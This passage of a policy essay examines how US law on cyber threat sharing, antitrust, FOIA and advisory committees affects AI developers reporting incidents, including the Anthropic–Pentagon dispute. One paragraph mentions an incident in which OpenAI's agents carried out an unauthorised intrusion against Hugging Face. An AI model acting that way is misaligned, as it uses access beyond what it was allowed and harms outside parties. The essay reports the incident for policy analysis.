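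Copying a rival's model by distillation is another awkward case. The act excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service, and distillation may involve little else. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that the law should "absolutely" add new ones for threats like distillation.

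The act is better suited to incidents than the European rule that refers to a "malicious actor". Under the act, an unauthorised intrusion can be a threat whether or not a person ordered it, so OpenAI could have shared the addresses and methods its agents used against Hugging Face. OpenAI's explanation of why managers overlooked the early warnings would be harder to fit into any definition, although other developers could learn at least as much from it.

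GAO convened experts from government, industry and universities for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which lists insufficient data sharing among the main challenges for defenders. Some of the experts said companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily because they were unsure about liability, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

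### Lapses and extensions

Congress set the act to expire after ten years, partly because critics distrusted the powers in it. It expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. A spending law revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It then lapsed again for three days before another spending law extended it to 30 September 2026.

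In September, a stopgap funding bill kept the act from lapsing a third time that autumn by moving its deadline to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, the House introduced another stopgap that would extend the act again and fund the government until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

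A long extension has support from both parties and the White House. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it because he wants the law to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has sponsored bills to extend the act to 2035, one of which would also have protected companies retroactively for the first lapse. In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to extend the act through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The chances of a long extension may improve in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored one of Peters's bills, to replace Paul as chair.

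When the act lapses, companies keep their protection for what they have already shared but not for anything new. Even so, Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing by October 2026. He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Both observations make sense, because an established exchange already has contracts, habits and trusted contacts, while a newcomer has to persuade its lawyers from scratch. AI developers are mostly newcomers, so an act that may expire in a few weeks is less useful to them than to banks.

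Daniel favoured extending the current text for a few years while Congress updates it for AI. That seems sensible, because a permanent extension without changes would leave the gaps in place, and waiting for perfect definitions could let it lapse again.

### What rivals may tell each other

Without the 2015 Act, companies would still have some reassurance on antitrust. In 2000 the Justice Department told a research group for the electricity industry that it had no plans to challenge the group's proposed exchange of cybersecurity information. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, issued a general statement that properly designed exchanges of this kind were unlikely to cause problems. They reasoned that technical details of an attack rarely help companies coordinate their prices. But such statements do not stop a private company from suing.

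Frontier AI developers can therefore exchange malware samples and suspicious addresses with little legal risk. Discussing what to do about a dangerous capability is riskier. Suppose six developers agree to hold back their next models until each has better safeguards. The agreement might prevent serious harm, but customers would have less choice, and a smaller rival could argue that the six were restricting supply. Neither the act nor the 2014 statement clearly protects such an agreement.

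Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. They could also avoid any agreement among themselves by reporting separately to an agency, which would decide whether to warn the others. It would be risky for Congress to exempt everything developers do in the name of safety from antitrust law, because the largest companies could then agree on which products reach the market and when.

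### INPO's reports and the Freedom of Information Act

Some of the most important law on confidential reports comes from a dispute over INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body. INPO gave the NRC its reports on incidents at plants, on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an arm of the consumer group Public Citizen, requested them under FOIA.

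The NRC relied on FOIA's exemption for confidential commercial information. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1974 that information was confidential if releasing it would probably make such information harder for the government to obtain in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. INPO argued that plant staff would be less frank if they expected the public to read what they said. Its opponents replied that the public had a strong interest in knowing about faults at nuclear plants, and that the NRC could force utilities to hand over the information anyway.

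The full federal appeals court in Washington ruled 7 to 4 for the NRC in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). It kept the old test for information that companies had to provide, but it let agencies withhold information given voluntarily if the supplier did not customarily release it to the public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the dissent. The critics' most practical worry was that an agency and an industry could keep embarrassing facts secret by agreeing to call a report voluntary. The majority thought FOIA did not require an agency to use its powers in the way that would make the most information public.

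The Supreme Court broadened the exemption in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A newspaper had asked for figures on how much individual shops received from the government's food aid programme. The court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, but left open whether the promise is essential. Congress had slightly narrowed the exemption in 2016 by generally requiring an agency to foresee some harm to an interest that the exemption protects before it withholds a record. Judges have disagreed about what this means for commercial information.

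A developer that gives CAISI an unpublished test result in confidence has a good chance of keeping it from the public, even if the 2015 Act does not cover it. Its case would be weaker for the kind of result it normally publishes with each new model. The developer should get the agency's promise of confidentiality in writing before sending anything.

FOIA's exemption does not stop Congress from demanding an AI developer's report, a court from ordering its release in a lawsuit, or one agency from showing it to another. State governments have their own public records laws, so a report to California's Office of Emergency Services needs separate protection.

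### Private meetings after CIPAC

The Federal Advisory Committee Act also complicates talks between officials and companies, because groups that give an agency collective advice usually have to announce their meetings and let the public attend. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and used its power to exempt the council from the act. Banks, telephone companies and other operators could then discuss weak points with several agencies in private.

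The department ended CIPAC in March 2025 as part of wider cuts to advisory bodies. Companies could still speak to an agency individually, but their lawyers had to consider whether regular joint meetings might have to be open to the public. In 2026 CISA gave notice of a replacement framework, ANCHOR-CI.

Such a framework would help AI developers because a faulty test setup or a new kind of misuse often concerns several of them at once, as well as the operators of systems the models might attack. But it only keeps the meeting private, so a developer that describes an incident there still needs the 2015 Act, or some other law, for protection against lawsuits and antitrust claims. The long gap between the two frameworks also shows how easily an administration can remove a protection that depends on a department's decision rather than a statute.

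### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company may also fear that officials will retaliate if it tells them something unwelcome or disagrees with them in public. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began over contract terms. The department wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

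On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Days later, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

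The government's main argument was that it could not depend on a supplier it did not trust. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company might disable or alter a model during a military operation. He also cited the company's insistence on limits stricter than the law, its questions about how the military had used Claude, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivering it, whatever the contract said, and that they would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had never spoken publicly.

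Anthropic replied that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers tested each model before use. The department had given the company a high-level security clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million while the same limits on use applied. In Anthropic's view, the government was punishing it for what it had said.

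The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed with Anthropic in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August. The judge found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a fair chance to respond. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department could still buy from someone else but could not impose such a broad punishment.

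The appeals court in Washington, reviewing the designation under the other law, ruled 2 to 1 for the government on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held the department had "ample support" for treating the use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. The majority also saw weighing the risks of a new technology as part of the defense secretary's job. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

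The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems under one law, but a different court has rejected the department's designation under the other.

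Anthropic was not punished for reporting a vulnerability or an incident, so the case is only indirect evidence about the risks of sharing. But part of what it told the department was safety information. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had explained in emails that the company's tests showed Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate. Michael is also building the system through which developers would report breaches to the government, and his memo may well make them reluctant to share bad news.

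Under the decision rule, this fear could cancel the effect of legal protection. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. If the developer in the earlier example saw a 0.1% chance that its report would lead to a $2 billion loss, its total cost with legal protection would rise by $2 million, from $0.5 million to $2.5 million, and it would again keep quiet.

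The 2015 Act would not clearly help, because it restricts how agencies regulate a company but not whether they buy from it. Congress could forbid officials to treat an honest report as a sign that the company is untrustworthy. The ban could not be absolute, because a department that learns of a dangerous flaw in software it uses must be able to stop using that software, whoever reported the flaw.

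### The case against broad immunity

Companies would like legal protection for everything they disclose, including the harm they have caused. The 2015 Act's protection is narrower, and there are good reasons to keep it narrow.

A company that can be sued has a reason to be careful. Suppose a developer's tests have a 2% chance of leading to a break-in that costs other companies $100 million, and spending $1 million on better isolation would reduce that chance to 0.2%. The spending would prevent an expected loss of $1.8 million, so it is worthwhile, and a developer that would have to pay for the damage has reason to do it. A developer that could escape liability by reporting the break-in afterwards would save $1 million by doing nothing. It might report accidents thoroughly but fail to prevent them, and the victims would have to pay for the damage.

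Broad immunity would also let companies choose what evidence courts could see. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, cites what the company told the attorney general's office. If telling one agency about an incident made the facts unusable everywhere, a company expecting a lawsuit would hurry to tell that agency everything. But using disclosures in court could also discourage candor, and OpenAI's lawyers may advise it to be less frank next time. Protecting the report but not the underlying facts is a reasonable compromise. Prosecutors could not use the report as evidence, but they could still demand the company's logs and question its staff.

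American aviation offers even narrower protection. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a programme run by NASA can avoid a fine or suspension, but accidents and crimes are not covered. A similar rule for AI developers could cover near misses that they report within days, but would exclude a break-in at another company or a problem that managers had known about and hidden.

The evidence that companies need much more protection is also weak. FS-ISAC's membership grew rapidly after the attacks on banks in 2012 and 2013, before the 2015 Act, and telephone companies had worked inside a government operations room since 1984. Daniel saw little change among existing members when the Act lapsed. Companies and their lobbyists have an obvious interest in describing liability as the main obstacle, because they lose nothing if it is removed but do lose something by sharing a commercially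 valuable warning.
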